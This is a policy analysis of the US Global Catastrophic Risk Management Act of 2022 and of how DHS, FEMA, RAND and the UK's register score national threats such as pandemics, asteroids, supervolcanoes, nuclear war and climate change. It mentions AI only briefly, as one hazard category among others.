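# How US agencies assess threats to human survival and plan to protect civilians

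## The 2022 law on global catastrophic risk and the agencies it put in charge

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law on 23 December 2022 as one title of the annual defense bill. It told the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess the risk of events that could set back civilization worldwide or kill everyone. They also had to write a strategy for keeping American civilians alive after a catastrophe and test it in an exercise. Officials usually judge disaster risk from past disasters, but global catastrophes have few precedents and human extinction has none. The agencies therefore have to use other evidence, such as scientific literature, expert forecasts, calculations and rehearsals. The main difficulty in carrying out the Act is deciding how far to trust such evidence.

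### How an ordinary disaster runs

Congress created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its work includes border control, airport security and civilian cyber defense, and FEMA is its disaster agency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act of 2025* (2026), FEMA began with an executive order in 1979 and was an independent agency for 24 years, until DHS absorbed it in March 2003. The move narrowed FEMA's mission and transferred many of its functions to the Secretary of Homeland Security. In 2006, after criticism of the federal response to Hurricane Katrina, Congress reversed many of these changes.

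When a disaster strikes, local officials such as a town's mayor lead the response, not FEMA. The governing law is the Stafford Act of 1988, and the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Primer on Responding to and Recovering from Major Disasters and Emergencies* (2023) describes the system as "bottom up". If a town runs short of resources, it can get help from voluntary organizations such as the Red Cross and from neighboring towns under mutual aid agreements, which set out beforehand how one place lends crews and equipment to another. The governor can add the state's resources and borrow from other states through an interstate compact. Federal help comes last, and by law it only supplements these other efforts.

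The governor has to request that help, following the steps in FEMA's *How a Disaster Gets Declared*. Federal and state staff, with local officials where possible, first inspect the damage together. The governor must send the request through the FEMA regional office within 30 days of the incident. In it, the governor must show that the state has put its own emergency plan into effect, estimate the damage and the aid needed, and certify that the state will pay its share. FEMA compares the likely cost of public repairs with the state's population, considers insurance and other recent disasters, and makes a recommendation to the president, who alone makes the decision.

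The president can declare an emergency or a major disaster. An emergency declaration is available whenever the president finds that federal help is needed, but it provides limited aid, mostly debris removal and protective measures. The state generally pays a quarter of the cost, and the president must report to Congress if the aid exceeds a nominal ceiling of $5 million. A major disaster declaration provides far more, including the rebuilding of roads and utilities and direct aid to households. It covers natural events, as well as fires, floods and explosions from any cause. A cyberattack or AI failure that caused no fire, flood or explosion would be hard to fit into that list. The president can declare some emergencies without a request, but according to FEMA's *Stafford Act* training page, a major disaster declaration requires a governor or tribal chief executive to certify that state or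 tribal and local governments are overwhelmed.

A governor can file a request before the damage inspection is finished if an event is obviously catastrophic, or request an emergency declaration before an approaching hurricane makes landfall. But every step depends on somebody outside the damaged area having resources to spare. Ohio can still send help after a hurricane in Louisiana, but a severe pandemic hits all fifty states in the same weeks, so mutual aid runs out even though every governor can still sign a request. After a nuclear war, the governor may be unreachable, the inspection team cannot travel, and a state with no revenue cannot pay a 25 percent cost share. The federal government has no higher level of government to turn to. Congress recognized this problem and told planners to assume that state and local governments are themselves badly hit or barely working and that the military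 can do little to help.

### Why the sponsors wanted a law

Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the bill in June 2022. In the Senate homeland security committee's announcement of its vote, *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, Portman said the COVID-19 pandemic had exposed deadly risks the country was not ready for, and gave new diseases and runaway AI as examples. In the earlier release, *Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, Peters emphasized keeping the country functioning and getting federal help to the people affected.

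The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs gave the fullest official explanation of the reasons for the bill in its accompanying report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). It argued that global catastrophes are unlikely and hard to foresee, but that the government should prepare for them because the harm would be so great. The committee took its list of dangers from the Global Challenges Foundation, a nonprofit that studies such risks. The list covers weapons of mass destruction, climate change, ecological collapse, pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes, and the abuse of new technology such as AI. Citing the National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments for US policymakers, the committee added that preparing for rare disasters is hard and expensive but provides some resilience. The argument fills about a page and doesn't estimate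 how likely any of these events is. This reflects how little information Congress had and helps explain why the bill put an assessment first.

A second argument concerned how the government divides its work. In *Ignoring global catastrophic risk threatens American national security*, Carson and Rogers, two former members of Congress who were campaigning for the bill, pointed out that the health department prepares for pandemics, NASA tracks asteroids and the State Department handles arms control, each with its own priorities and sense of urgency. They wrote that nobody had ever made a coordinated assessment of all the threats. Without one, they argued, nobody can tell whether the money and attention going to one threat would do more good on another.

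### What the Act's terms mean

Title 6 of the U.S. Code, which covers domestic security, defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Many philosophers use the term more broadly, to include a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Title 6 defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale. Congress set no threshold of deaths or economic loss for either term, so whoever writes the assessment has to decide which harms or setbacks are significant.

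A catastrophic incident is much smaller. The term covers any natural or man-made disaster, such as a very bad hurricane, that causes extraordinary casualties or damage, mass evacuations or severe disruption "in an area". The impact may be national and long-lasting, but it does not have to be.

The two halves of the Act use different terms. The assessment covers global catastrophic and existential risk. The strategy covers catastrophic incidents and the basic needs of civilians in the United States: food, water, shelter, basic communications, sanitation and health services, and public safety. No provision requires the strategy to address the worst threats identified in the assessment. The definition of a catastrophic incident would let officials write the strategy around a great earthquake on the West Coast and leave out nuclear winter. The planning assumptions suggest a broader scope, since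 they describe a country in much worse shape than after any hurricane. But no relief strategy could help after human extinction, which can only be prevented, and the Act doesn't require anyone to take preventive action.

The Act also defines "global catastrophic and existential threats". Its examples are nuclear war, the worst kinds of pandemic, supervolcanoes, collisions with asteroids or comets, abrupt and drastic climate change, and harm from emerging technologies, whether deliberate or not. AI falls under the last example but is not named, although both sponsors' announcements had mentioned it. The final wording also covers less severe threats than the Senate bill, which required a threat to be capable of significantly harming or destroying civilization at the global scale, or of causing extinction. Under the Act, a threat qualifies if it may cause the systemic failure or destruction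 of critical infrastructure.

### What the assessment report must contain

The report goes to four committees of Congress, two in each chamber. Under the U.S. Code it must include:

- expert estimates of cumulative global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences;
- expert-informed analyses of the most worrying individual threats, with their uncertainties, and with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences "where reasonably feasible and credible";
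- a comprehensive list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones;
- technical assessments, and explanations for lay readers, of what each risk is like and what drives it;
- an account of what limits the Secretary's ability to assess the risk, and how research, money or new powers could help;
- a forecast of whether and why the risk will rise or fall significantly in the next ten years;
- proposals for assessing the risk better in future;
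- recommendations for legislation to support that assessment.

A ninth item lets the Secretary add other matters. The Secretary must also consult regularly with experts on each of the example threats.

The first item is the most demanding. "Cumulative" risk is added up over time and across threats. If a threat has the same chance p of striking each year, and the years are independent, its chance of striking at least once in 30 years is 1 − (1 − p)^30. An annual chance of one in a thousand therefore becomes about 3 percent over 30 years. Two unrelated threats of 3 percent each give a combined chance of just under 6 percent. Real threats may be related, though. A crop failure could start a war, and a war could wreck the health system that would have contained an epidemic, so a sound estimate of the total has to account for how threats affect each other.

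The Act sensibly requires separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. A single score that multiplied the two could be the same for a fairly likely disaster that kills thousands and a very unlikely one that kills billions, and a planner would want to treat those differently. Oddly, officials may omit the separate estimates for a particular threat if they find them infeasible or not credible, but this exemption does not cover the cumulative estimate. Read literally, the Act lets the Secretary decline to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war while still requiring experts to estimate a total that includes it. That total can hardly be more credible than its largest components. The Act explicitly calls for a quantitative answer only for the ten-year forecast.

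### A chain of deadlines with a missing link

The Secretary had to submit the assessment report within one year of enactment, by 23 December 2023, and must submit another every ten years, so the next is due in 2033. The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), a commentary published on 13 November, says the first assessment came out two weeks earlier, about ten months after the deadline. The research organization RAND wrote the assessment for DHS and FEMA. Ten years is a long gap for a subject that includes emerging technology, and the Act neither forbids nor requires an earlier update.

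The Secretary must then add the strategy as an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan, the standing plans that set out how federal agencies work together in a disaster. The U.S. Code sets no deadline for this step. Within one year after the annex is in place, the FEMA Administrator must lead an exercise to test the strategy as part of the national exercise program, which the government uses to test its preparedness plans. Within one year after the exercise, the Secretary must send Congress a description of the work on the strategy and an after-action report on what went well and badly. The Secretary must also give Congress recommendations on preparedness gaps and any extra powers agencies need, but these have no separate deadline.

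Every later deadline therefore runs from the date the Secretary adds the annex. Congress can expect an exercise within twelve months of that date and an after-action report within twenty-four. If the Secretary never adds the annex, neither falls due, and no one has missed a deadline. An official short of staff and money would have an obvious reason to leave the annex until last.

The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) contains both the bill as Portman and Peters introduced it and the committee's substitute. The original text gave the president one year to produce the strategy, 90 more days to issue a plan for carrying it out, and another year to have the exercise done. Counting from the day the Act became law, the exercise would have been due by March 2025 and the report on it by March 2026. The committee's substitute turned the strategy into an annex and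 dropped its deadline.

### From a presidential committee to a coordinating secretary

The Senate committee's bill put the president in charge, supported by an interagency committee co-chaired by a senior representative of the president and a deputy administrator of FEMA. The final Act dropped the interagency committee. It has the Secretary of Homeland Security and the FEMA administrator coordinate the assessment with "senior designees" of a long list of officials, from the national security adviser to the head of NASA. The Act's list leaves out the Director of National Intelligence and the chair of the Federal Reserve, who were both on the Senate's list.

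| | Bill as introduced, June 2022 | Committee's version, December 2022 | The 2022 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | President, with interagency committee | President, with interagency committee | Secretary of Homeland Security, with FEMA Administrator |
| Assessment report | Within 1 year, once | Within 1 year, then every 10 years | Within 1 year, then every 10 years |
| Forecast of rising or falling risk | 30 years | 30 years | 10 years |
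| Review of intelligence and early warning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report on continuity of government | Within 180 days of the assessment | Within 180 days of the assessment | None |
| Civilian-protection strategy | Within 1 year | No deadline | No deadline |
| Separate implementation plan | Within 90 days of the strategy | None | None |
| Exercise | Within 1 year of the implementation plan | Within 1 year of the annex | Within 1 year of the annex |
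| Strategy open to the public | Yes, with a restricted annex allowed | Yes, with a restricted annex allowed | No provision |

The continuity report would have examined whether the plans for keeping the federal government running could survive each kind of catastrophe. Carson and Rogers had called such plans the "last line of defense" and treated their review as half the bill's purpose. The public-availability clause was also dropped, so the Secretary could complete the annex and outsiders might have no way to read it, or even to know that the time limit for the exercise had started to run.

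The final section of the Act further limits the Secretary of Homeland Security, giving the office no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports. The Secretary can therefore ask the Energy or Defense Department for a designee and for information, but gains no power to settle a disagreement between them, as a White House co-chair speaking for the president might have done. The exception does not mention the strategy. To carry out what the annex proposes, agencies must use powers they already hold, chiefly under the Stafford Act, unless Congress acts on the recommendations for new ones. The Act also appropriates no money. The Congressional Budget Office found that the Senate bill would not affect direct spending, in an estimate printed with the report of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. It did not estimate what agencies would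 have to spend from their annual budgets to carry out the bill.

FEMA, which has to lead the exercise, is changing. In August 2026, more than eighteen months into President Trump's second term, Cameron Hamilton became the term's first permanent FEMA administrator (Frank, *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*, 2026). A House committee voted 57 to 3 in September 2025 for a bill that would take FEMA out of DHS and make it independent again, but the Congressional Research Service reported that the bill had no Senate companion as of July 2026. If it passed, the official who must produce the strategy and the official who must test it would work in separate agencies. The administration also says it intends to move more responsibility for disasters to the states. Hamilton told a House panel in November 2026 that stronger states make a more capable and resilient nation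 (News From The States, *FEMA chief, US House members push for emergency management changes*, 2026). That may well be right for hurricanes and floods, but the strategy that the 2022 Act requires has to work when the states have largely stopped functioning.

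## How governments score and rank national threats

Governments were comparing dangers as different as floods and terrorist bombs long before the 2022 Act. They usually estimate how likely each danger is and how much harm it would do, and some publish the results as a national risk register. US agencies have used versions of this method since 2011, so it was an obvious starting point for the assessment that Congress ordered. The method works tolerably well for disasters that recur every few years or decades, but badly for threats that could set back civilization.

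### One pandemic, step by step

Analysts first turn a general danger into a scenario, usually a "reasonable worst case". RAND's methods report for DHS, *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (Willis, Tighe and colleagues, 2018), defines this as an extreme event that could serve as a basis for contingency planning but is not the worst event possible. For pandemics, DHS has used a severe influenza outbreak in which a quarter of the population falls ill.

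The second step is to estimate how likely the scenario is within a fixed period. A working draft of the *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), the main US assessment of this kind, gives a best estimate of 0.033 influenza pandemics a year, or one about every 30 years, with a low estimate of 0.017 and a high one of 0.10. About one pandemic in ten is severe, so the best estimate for severe pandemics is 0.0033 a year, or one in about 300 years. In 2011 DHS analysts looked five years ahead, according to the draft. The chance of at least one severe pandemic in five years is 1 − (1 − 0.0033)^5, or about 1.6 percent. The low and high estimates give 0.8 and 4.9 percent.

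Analysts then score the harms. *Assessing Homeland Security Risks* (Lundberg and Willis, 2015) compares ten hazards to the United States using published data. It estimates that the worst influenza pandemic would kill between 300,000 and 2 million Americans and cause $70 billion to $200 billion in economic damage. It rates the pandemic's disruption of government as moderate to high and its environmental damage as low.

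Finally, many governments place the scenario on a grid called a risk matrix, with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. If one likelihood band runs from 1 to 5 percent over five years and the highest impact band starts at 1,000 deaths, the severe pandemic goes in the 1 to 5 percent column and the top row. The low estimate would move it to the next lower likelihood column. Officials can then compare the pandemic with a flood or a cyberattack on the same grid.

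### The 2011 national assessment

A presidential directive of March 2011 called for preparation against the threats that pose the greatest risk to the country, and DHS led an assessment to identify them. An unclassified edition of the *Strategic National Risk Assessment* describes it as the first US national risk assessment. A central aim was to compare attacks numerically with natural and accidental hazards.

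The public summary, DHS's *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), lists 23 events: nine natural hazards, four kinds of accident and ten kinds of attack. Most of the thresholds for inclusion were low. An earthquake, flood, hurricane or wildfire qualified if it caused more than $100 million in direct losses, and a dam failure qualified if it killed one person. DHS included only events with a clear beginning and end, so it left out gradual economic, environmental and social trends.

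For each event, analysts estimated its annual frequency and six kinds of harm: deaths, injuries and illnesses, direct economic costs, displacement, psychological distress and environmental damage. They gave low, best and high values, but described events in words where the numbers were too weak, as with severe space weather. They put no dollar value on deaths and did not combine the six harms into a single score, which they thought infeasible. They said the estimates were precise enough only for rough comparisons, to within a factor of ten.

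DHS classified most of the results, so the public cannot see which threat ranked worst. The published findings are broad, for example that many of the events could happen more than once in ten years and that a virulent influenza strain could kill hundreds of thousands of Americans. DHS used the assessment to choose the "core capabilities" in the National Preparedness Goal, the federal statement of what the country must be able to do in an emergency.

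### How RAND chose hazards for DHS in 2018

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later criticized DHS for failing to document how it identified threats in the strategy reviews it conducts every four years. Without that record, nobody could check the results or test the assumptions. In 2016 DHS asked RAND for a method that others could repeat.

Willis and colleagues collected 85 threats and hazards from earlier DHS work and merged overlapping ones into 34. They then tested whether each one came from outside the homeland security system, appeared in the department's strategy documents and could cause significant harm. DHS also had to have a leading or major supporting role in dealing with it, and it had to be an event or a persistent phenomenon in its own right. Climate change failed the last test because RAND treated it as something that alters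 other hazards, such as floods and hurricanes.

Twenty-three candidates passed, and then DHS agencies argued about the list. FEMA got drought and wildfire added by pointing to the department's role in reducing those risks. Customs and Border Protection did the same for counterfeit goods, while heat waves stayed out. The final list had 28 entries, including human trafficking, hurricanes and nuclear attack by terrorists. This was a reasonable way to decide what DHS should manage, but it meant that a threat's place on the list depended partly on which agency was responsible for it.

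RAND found almost 100 measures of harm in earlier studies and cut them to seven: deaths, injuries and illnesses, public confidence in safety, economic damage, disruption of infrastructure, environmental damage, and disruption of essential government functions. For deaths, injuries, and economic damage, analysts recorded both the yearly average and the worst single episode. They also described how often each hazard occurs (on a scale from daily to once in a thousand years), how predictable it is, and how precise the estimates are.

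The evidence behind these descriptions was uneven. RAND used data from DHS agencies and published literature but did not ask the FBI for its information on terrorism. Willis and colleagues acknowledged that large gaps remained for attacks that have never happened, and that another group following the same steps might choose different hazards. DHS restricted the 28 summary sheets to official use, and the public methods report contains no ranking.

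### What happened when people ranked ten hazards

RAND's slide presentation *Overview of the Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* describes how people could use such sheets to rank hazards. Participants first rank the hazards alone. They then see a second ranking, calculated from how much weight they give to each kind of harm, and revise their own. Groups of 8 to 20 people discuss the hazards and agree on a group ranking. Each person then gives a final ranking, which may differ from the group's. The process takes five or six hours.

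For the trial in the slides, RAND recruited 26 members of the public in Pittsburgh and Los Angeles, online or through school parent associations, and had them rank the ten hazards that Lundberg and Willis studied. It compared their rankings with those from a May 2013 national survey, in which 528 people read a short summary and a data table before ranking the same hazards. The table below shows the average ranks, where 1 is the greatest concern, beside the death estimates from Lundberg and Willis.

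| Hazard | Average deaths per year | Deaths in the worst single event | Workshop rank | Survey rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 4,000 | 300,000–2,000,000 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Hurricanes | 40 | 2,000–4,000 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| Earthquakes | 100 | 5,000–20,000 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Tornadoes | 40 | 300–700 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Terrorist nuclear detonation | 200 | 100,000–800,000 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Terrorist bombings | 10 | 200–2,000 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
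| Toxic chemical accident | 8 | 3,000–20,000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| Oil spills | 1 | 200 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Anthrax attack | 20 | 3,000–20,000 | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | 0 | 0–10 | 9.2 | 5.0 |

The survey respondents worried most about terrorist bombings, while the workshop participants, who had hours to study the data, worried most about pandemics and natural disasters. The participants' ranking correlated closely with average deaths per year (0.83, where 1 is a perfect match) but less closely with deaths in the worst event (0.58). They ranked a terrorist nuclear bomb, which might kill 800,000 people, slightly below tornadoes, whose worst estimate is 700 deaths.

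That judgment may be defensible for a department dividing up an annual budget. But the 2022 Act concerns disasters whose main feature is their size, and these participants did not put size first even after studying the data carefully. The trial had 26 volunteers, so it can't show how experts or officials would choose.

Participants' rankings became more similar after deliberation. The average correlation between them rose from between 0.15 and 0.44 at the start, depending on the session, to between 0.54 and 0.77 at the end. RAND reports similar results from earlier trials, which included more than 200 risk managers. Agreement helps set priorities, but people can agree on a ranking based on poor estimates.

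### The missing US register and FEMA's risk index

In March 2025 President Trump ordered a National Risk Register. The White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) gave the national security adviser 240 days, until 13 November 2025, to coordinate its development. The register was supposed to quantify "natural and malign risks" to national infrastructure and its users. Those numbers would guide intelligence agencies, federal budget priorities, and state and private investment.

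In June, seven months after that deadline, the White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) still referred to the register's future "implementation". No public version appears to exist as of early December 2026, although officials may have an unpublished one.

Even a finished register might cover little of what the 2022 Act requires. An AI system that failed by accident, for example, would be neither a natural risk nor a malign one. The strategy also calls for "realistic assessments rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". That advice is sensible for choosing which bridges to strengthen, but an official could easily use it to dismiss a supervolcano as speculative, and the Act requires a comprehensive list of threats that includes very unlikely ones.

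FEMA's public National Risk Index scores every US county for 18 natural hazards. GAO's *Disaster Risk* (2026), an audit published in September, explains the calculation. For each hazard, FEMA estimates an average yearly loss from three things: how often the hazard occurs, which people, buildings and crops are exposed to it, and what share of them was lost in past events. It then adjusts the result for the community's social vulnerability and ability to recover.

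This calculation depends heavily on records of past losses, which are long for tornadoes but do not exist for a hazard that has never struck. FEMA mainly chose hazards that appeared in at least half of the states' plans. It left out those that are not natural, such as dam failures, and those without national data. The index therefore excludes nuclear war and AI.

GAO found weaknesses even in this narrower task. FEMA had not consistently run sensitivity analyses, which test how much results change when the inputs change. In late 2025, FEMA replaced its social vulnerability data with a Census Bureau product that its own expert group had earlier judged unsuitable. More than half of US counties got a different vulnerability value, but FEMA did not check how this affected their overall risk scores. GAO also found that FEMA gave local planners too little guidance on using the results.

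GAO recommended consistent sensitivity analyses, and DHS refused. The department argued that it had already done one and needed no more because no further data updates were planned. GAO replied that comparing the old and new vulnerability values was not the same as testing the final scores. GAO has the better argument, because people will keep using the scores whether or not FEMA updates them. The dispute is also a bad sign for harder assessments. If officials do not know how sensitive the rankings are for floods and tornadoes, which happen every year, they will know even less about a ranking of threats with no historical record.

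### Britain's public register

Britain publishes much more of its ranking than the United States does. In July 2026 the government updated its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, the new edition adds seven risks, including interference in elections and other democratic processes; cyberattacks on water systems, data infrastructure and police systems; and large accidental computer failures like the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. The government removed disruption of Russian gas supplies because Britain now relies on them less.

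*Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* (Muncaster, 2026) emphasizes the government's warnings about catastrophic cyberattacks. The Cabinet Office linked the new cyber risks to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI. Its announcement therefore presents AI as making other threats worse, and does not mention a separate scenario in which people lose control of an AI system.

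The changes show that regular updates help keep outdated estimates out of threat rankings. In research done in 2010 and early 2011, Lundberg and Willis estimated that the worst cyberattack on US infrastructure would kill at most ten people. A ranking that still used that figure would be badly wrong about the threat today. But the 2022 Act requires a new assessment only every ten years.

The Cabinet Office calls the register a planning tool and says it is not meant to predict events. Like the 2011 US assessment, the register has a short time horizon. The 2023 edition covered the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, and the next two years for deliberate attacks.

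### Why the method fails on extreme events

A short horizon makes rare threats look negligible. The severe pandemic in the worked example has a 1.6 percent chance of happening in five years, but a 9.4 percent chance in the 30 years that the 2022 Act specifies. Five years may suit budget planning, but it is too short for deciding whether to build something whose benefits take decades to appear, such as a food system that could survive a year without a normal harvest.

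The rules for choosing hazards exclude many of the worst threats before anyone scores them. The 2022 Act gives six examples of global catastrophic threats, and the 2011 list fully covers at most one of them, a severe pandemic. Its nuclear event is a single terrorist bomb, and its volcanic event is an eruption in the Pacific Northwest. It omits asteroids and abrupt climate change, and has no general entry for emerging technology. RAND's 2018 list has mostly the same gaps. DHS acknowledged in 2011 that where it relied on historical data, it might have missed unlikely events with very large consequences.

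The grid then hides differences in size among the threats that remain. If the top row starts at 1,000 deaths, it includes a chemical accident that kills 3,000 people, a nuclear bomb that kills 800,000, and a global catastrophe. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing from the UN's disaster office and the International Science Council, uses a common threshold for global catastrophic risk, which is the death of at least 10 percent of the world's population. That would be more than 800 million people, about 100 times the toll of COVID-19. Analysts could add higher rows, but most national planners have no reason to.

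Multiplying likelihood and impact scores also underrates rare disasters when each step up in score means a tenfold increase. Suppose both scores run from 1 to 5. A hazard that scores 3 on both has the same expected loss as one that scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, because the second is a hundred times less likely and a hundred times worse. Multiplication gives the first hazard 9 points and the second only 5, while addition correctly gives both 6.

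The estimates are uncertain, and better arithmetic would not fix that. Lundberg and Willis compared all 45 pairs of their ten hazards. In 26 pairs, the ranges for average deaths per year overlapped, so it was unclear which hazard was worse on that measure. For some hazards and harms, the high estimate was more than a thousand times the low one. Terrorism was especially difficult to estimate because attackers choose when to strike and adapt to defenses, so past frequency may be a poor guide. Some researchers doubt that anyone should give probabilities for such events.

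The ranges for deaths in the worst single event overlapped in only 8 of the 45 pairs. The uncertainty about rare hazards is therefore more about how often they happen than how bad they would be. This is a good reason to assess likelihood and consequences separately, as Congress required in the 2022 Act. An agency may know enough to plan for a disaster's effects even if it has little idea when it will happen.

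Finally, a grid usually scores each hazard as if it happened alone. Suppose two disasters each have a 1 percent chance in a given period. If they are independent, the chance of both is 0.01 percent. If the first makes the second ten times as likely, the chance of both is 0.1 percent, but each disaster stays in the same square of the grid. DHS noted in 2011 that a cyberattack could cause the power grid or the financial system to fail. According to DHS (2015), however, the department left the links between risks to separate studies.

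Stauffer and colleagues started from these links. They reviewed the literature and surveyed specialists about which of 302 recognized hazards could escalate into a global catastrophe. They identified only ten, including deadly pandemics, volcanic gases, nuclear weapons and international armed conflict. They added climate change and AI as processes that can create or worsen other hazards, and noted that the original 302 did not seem to include hazards from AI. The list relies largely on expert opinion and doesn't rank the ten hazards, but it includes climate change and AI, which lists of separate events tend to miss. RAND had excluded climate change from its 2018 list because it affects other hazards, which is the same reason Stauffer and colleagues added it.

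### The case for a common scale

Despite these faults, there is a good argument for making agencies use one scale. Officials who advised RAND on the 2018 project said that parts of DHS understood risk differently and had no common strategy for comparing different kinds of risk. Most had seen only a slide presentation about the department's previous ranking, not the final product. In those conditions, each agency can treat its own threat as the most urgent without having to answer other agencies' claims.

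Willis and colleagues argue that a shared description helps separate three kinds of disagreement. People may define a hazard differently, have the facts wrong, or care about different harms. Common definitions and data can reduce the first two. The third is a difference in values, which officials should debate openly. The workshop results give this argument some support, since people with the same information came closer to agreement but kept some of their differences.

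Governments can compare threats on a common scale without combining every harm into a single number. In a 2010 review, the National Academies, which advise the government on science, argued that DHS should not reduce all its risks to one quantitative measure. Lundberg and Willis agreed. They preferred to show deaths, economic damage and other harms side by side and let decision-makers weigh them. Analysts could extend such a display to global catastrophes by using a longer time horizon and setting no upper limit on harm. In its 2024 assessment for the 2022 Act, RAND used a different framework from its 2018 one.

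Whether a ranking leads to action depends on who has to respond to it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, interviewed a US official for its *Managing Emerging Critical Risks*. The official said that DHS had no office responsible for assessing risk across the whole homeland security system. A pilot project with RAND took three to four years to produce ten papers on emerging risks. Senior leaders mostly decided which risks got attention, and they could be reluctant to take on a new one without extra money because they might be blamed if something went wrong. A common scale can show that no agency is in charge of a serious threat, but someone with authority over the agencies still has to assign the job and pay for it.

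## The 2024 federal assessment of natural hazards, pandemics, climate change and nuclear war

Congress ordered the assessment that RAND published as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. In it, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) examined what causes each of six very different threats, how much harm it could do, how good the evidence is, and whether the risk will change over the next ten years, rather than using a risk matrix. They concluded that global catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably keep rising, mainly because of human activity. Their evidence is strong for asteroids and for the climate of the next few decades, but weak for engineered pandemics and for how any disaster might lead to the collapse of civilization.

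### A literature review by six small teams

The assessment is a review of published research. Twelve RAND researchers worked in six teams, one for each threat, and the asteroid team had one member. They searched research databases by keyword and summarized the unclassified work they found. They did no new modeling and did not survey experts.

This approach makes the assessment easy to check, because readers can trace most claims to a source. But it also leaves the assessment with the same gaps as the literature. Leaving out classified work probably mattered most for nuclear war and biological weapons, where governments hold much of the evidence. The review is also becoming outdated, since its COVID-19 figures stop in September 2023.

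Willis and colleagues narrowed the Act's category of emerging technologies to AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms such as viruses), and covered synthetic biology in the pandemic chapter. They treated the six threats as the ones the Act singled out and did not compile the longer list it requires. In the framework chapter, they use a severe solar storm, which could disable power grids, only to illustrate how to manage a risk.

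### Four kinds of harm

Each team considered four kinds of harm:

- **Deaths**, on a scale from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more".
- **Ecosystem instability**, meaning damage to the natural systems that people depend on for food, water and a livable climate.
- **Societal instability**, meaning disruption of the economy and government.
- **Reduced human capability**, meaning the loss of things such as bodily health, relationships with others and control over one's surroundings. The idea comes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum.

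For the last three, the teams also considered how intense the damage would be, how far it would spread and how long it would last. Willis and colleagues wanted to include disasters that kill relatively few people but bring government and society to a halt, which is a sensible aim for a law about setbacks to civilization. However, they did not say how much of each harm makes a catastrophe. They cited a threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, from a paper submitted to the UN's disaster office, and said they would use it alongside other measures. The climate chapter uses a far higher threshold, the death of a quarter of the population. COVID-19, with about 7 million reported deaths, falls short of both death thresholds, while the 1918 influenza passes only the lower one.

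The framework also covers what happens after the initial disaster. The researchers had high confidence that humanity can recover from events short of a catastrophe and that extinction is permanent. They had medium confidence in what they knew about recovery from catastrophes, because history provides some examples. They had low confidence in their understanding of the rest, including how a disaster might lead to collapse or extinction and whether people could rebuild after a collapse. They stressed that low confidence means the current understanding could easily change, not that an outcome is improbable.

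The framework's labels for uncertainty are confusing. Risk analysts normally call uncertainty "epistemic" if more knowledge could reduce it and "aleatory" if it comes from chance. Willis and colleagues define aleatory uncertainty as knowable and epistemic uncertainty as unknowable, but the asteroid chapter uses the words in roughly the normal way. The assessment's descriptions of uncertainty are therefore a better guide than these labels for deciding what research to fund.

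The table gives the main findings for the five threats other than AI.

| Threat | Likelihood | Deaths | Risk over the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | About 30 m wide: every 100 years; 300 m: every 100,000 years; 3,000 m: every 10 million years | Tens of thousands from a small asteroid near a city; possible extinction from the largest | Falling for asteroids, steady for comets |
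| Supereruption | 6.7 in 100,000 per year | Hundreds of millions to billions | Steady |
| Pandemic | Natural pandemic like COVID-19 possibly every 25 to 50 years; no firm estimate for engineered ones | 7 million reported from COVID-19; 50 to 100 million in 1918 | Rising |
| Nuclear war | From negligible to more than 80 percent this century | Hundreds of millions directly, possibly billions indirectly | Rising |
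| Climate change | Warming above 2°C: more than 90 percent this century; above 4°C: less than 1 percent | About 529,000 a year by 2050 in one projection | Rising |

### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

Asteroids are the best understood of these threats. The return times in the table imply a 26 percent chance that a 30-meter asteroid, which could devastate a city, will hit Earth within 30 years, the period named in the Act. The chance is 0.03 percent for a 300-meter asteroid, which could devastate a country, and 0.0003 percent for a 3,000-meter one, which could cause global destruction.

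Even that tiny figure is probably too high for the largest asteroids. It is an average over millions of years, and astronomers have found most of those wider than 1 kilometer that could hit the Earth. None of those found poses a risk for at least a century. Many smaller asteroids remain undiscovered. A 60-meter asteroid that struck near a medium-sized American city would release about as much energy as an 11-megaton nuclear bomb and probably kill tens of thousands of people.

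Comets account for less than 1 percent of the impact risk, but they are harder to guard against than asteroids. They tend to be larger and faster, and astronomers may spot one only months or a few years before it hits, which is probably too late to deflect it.

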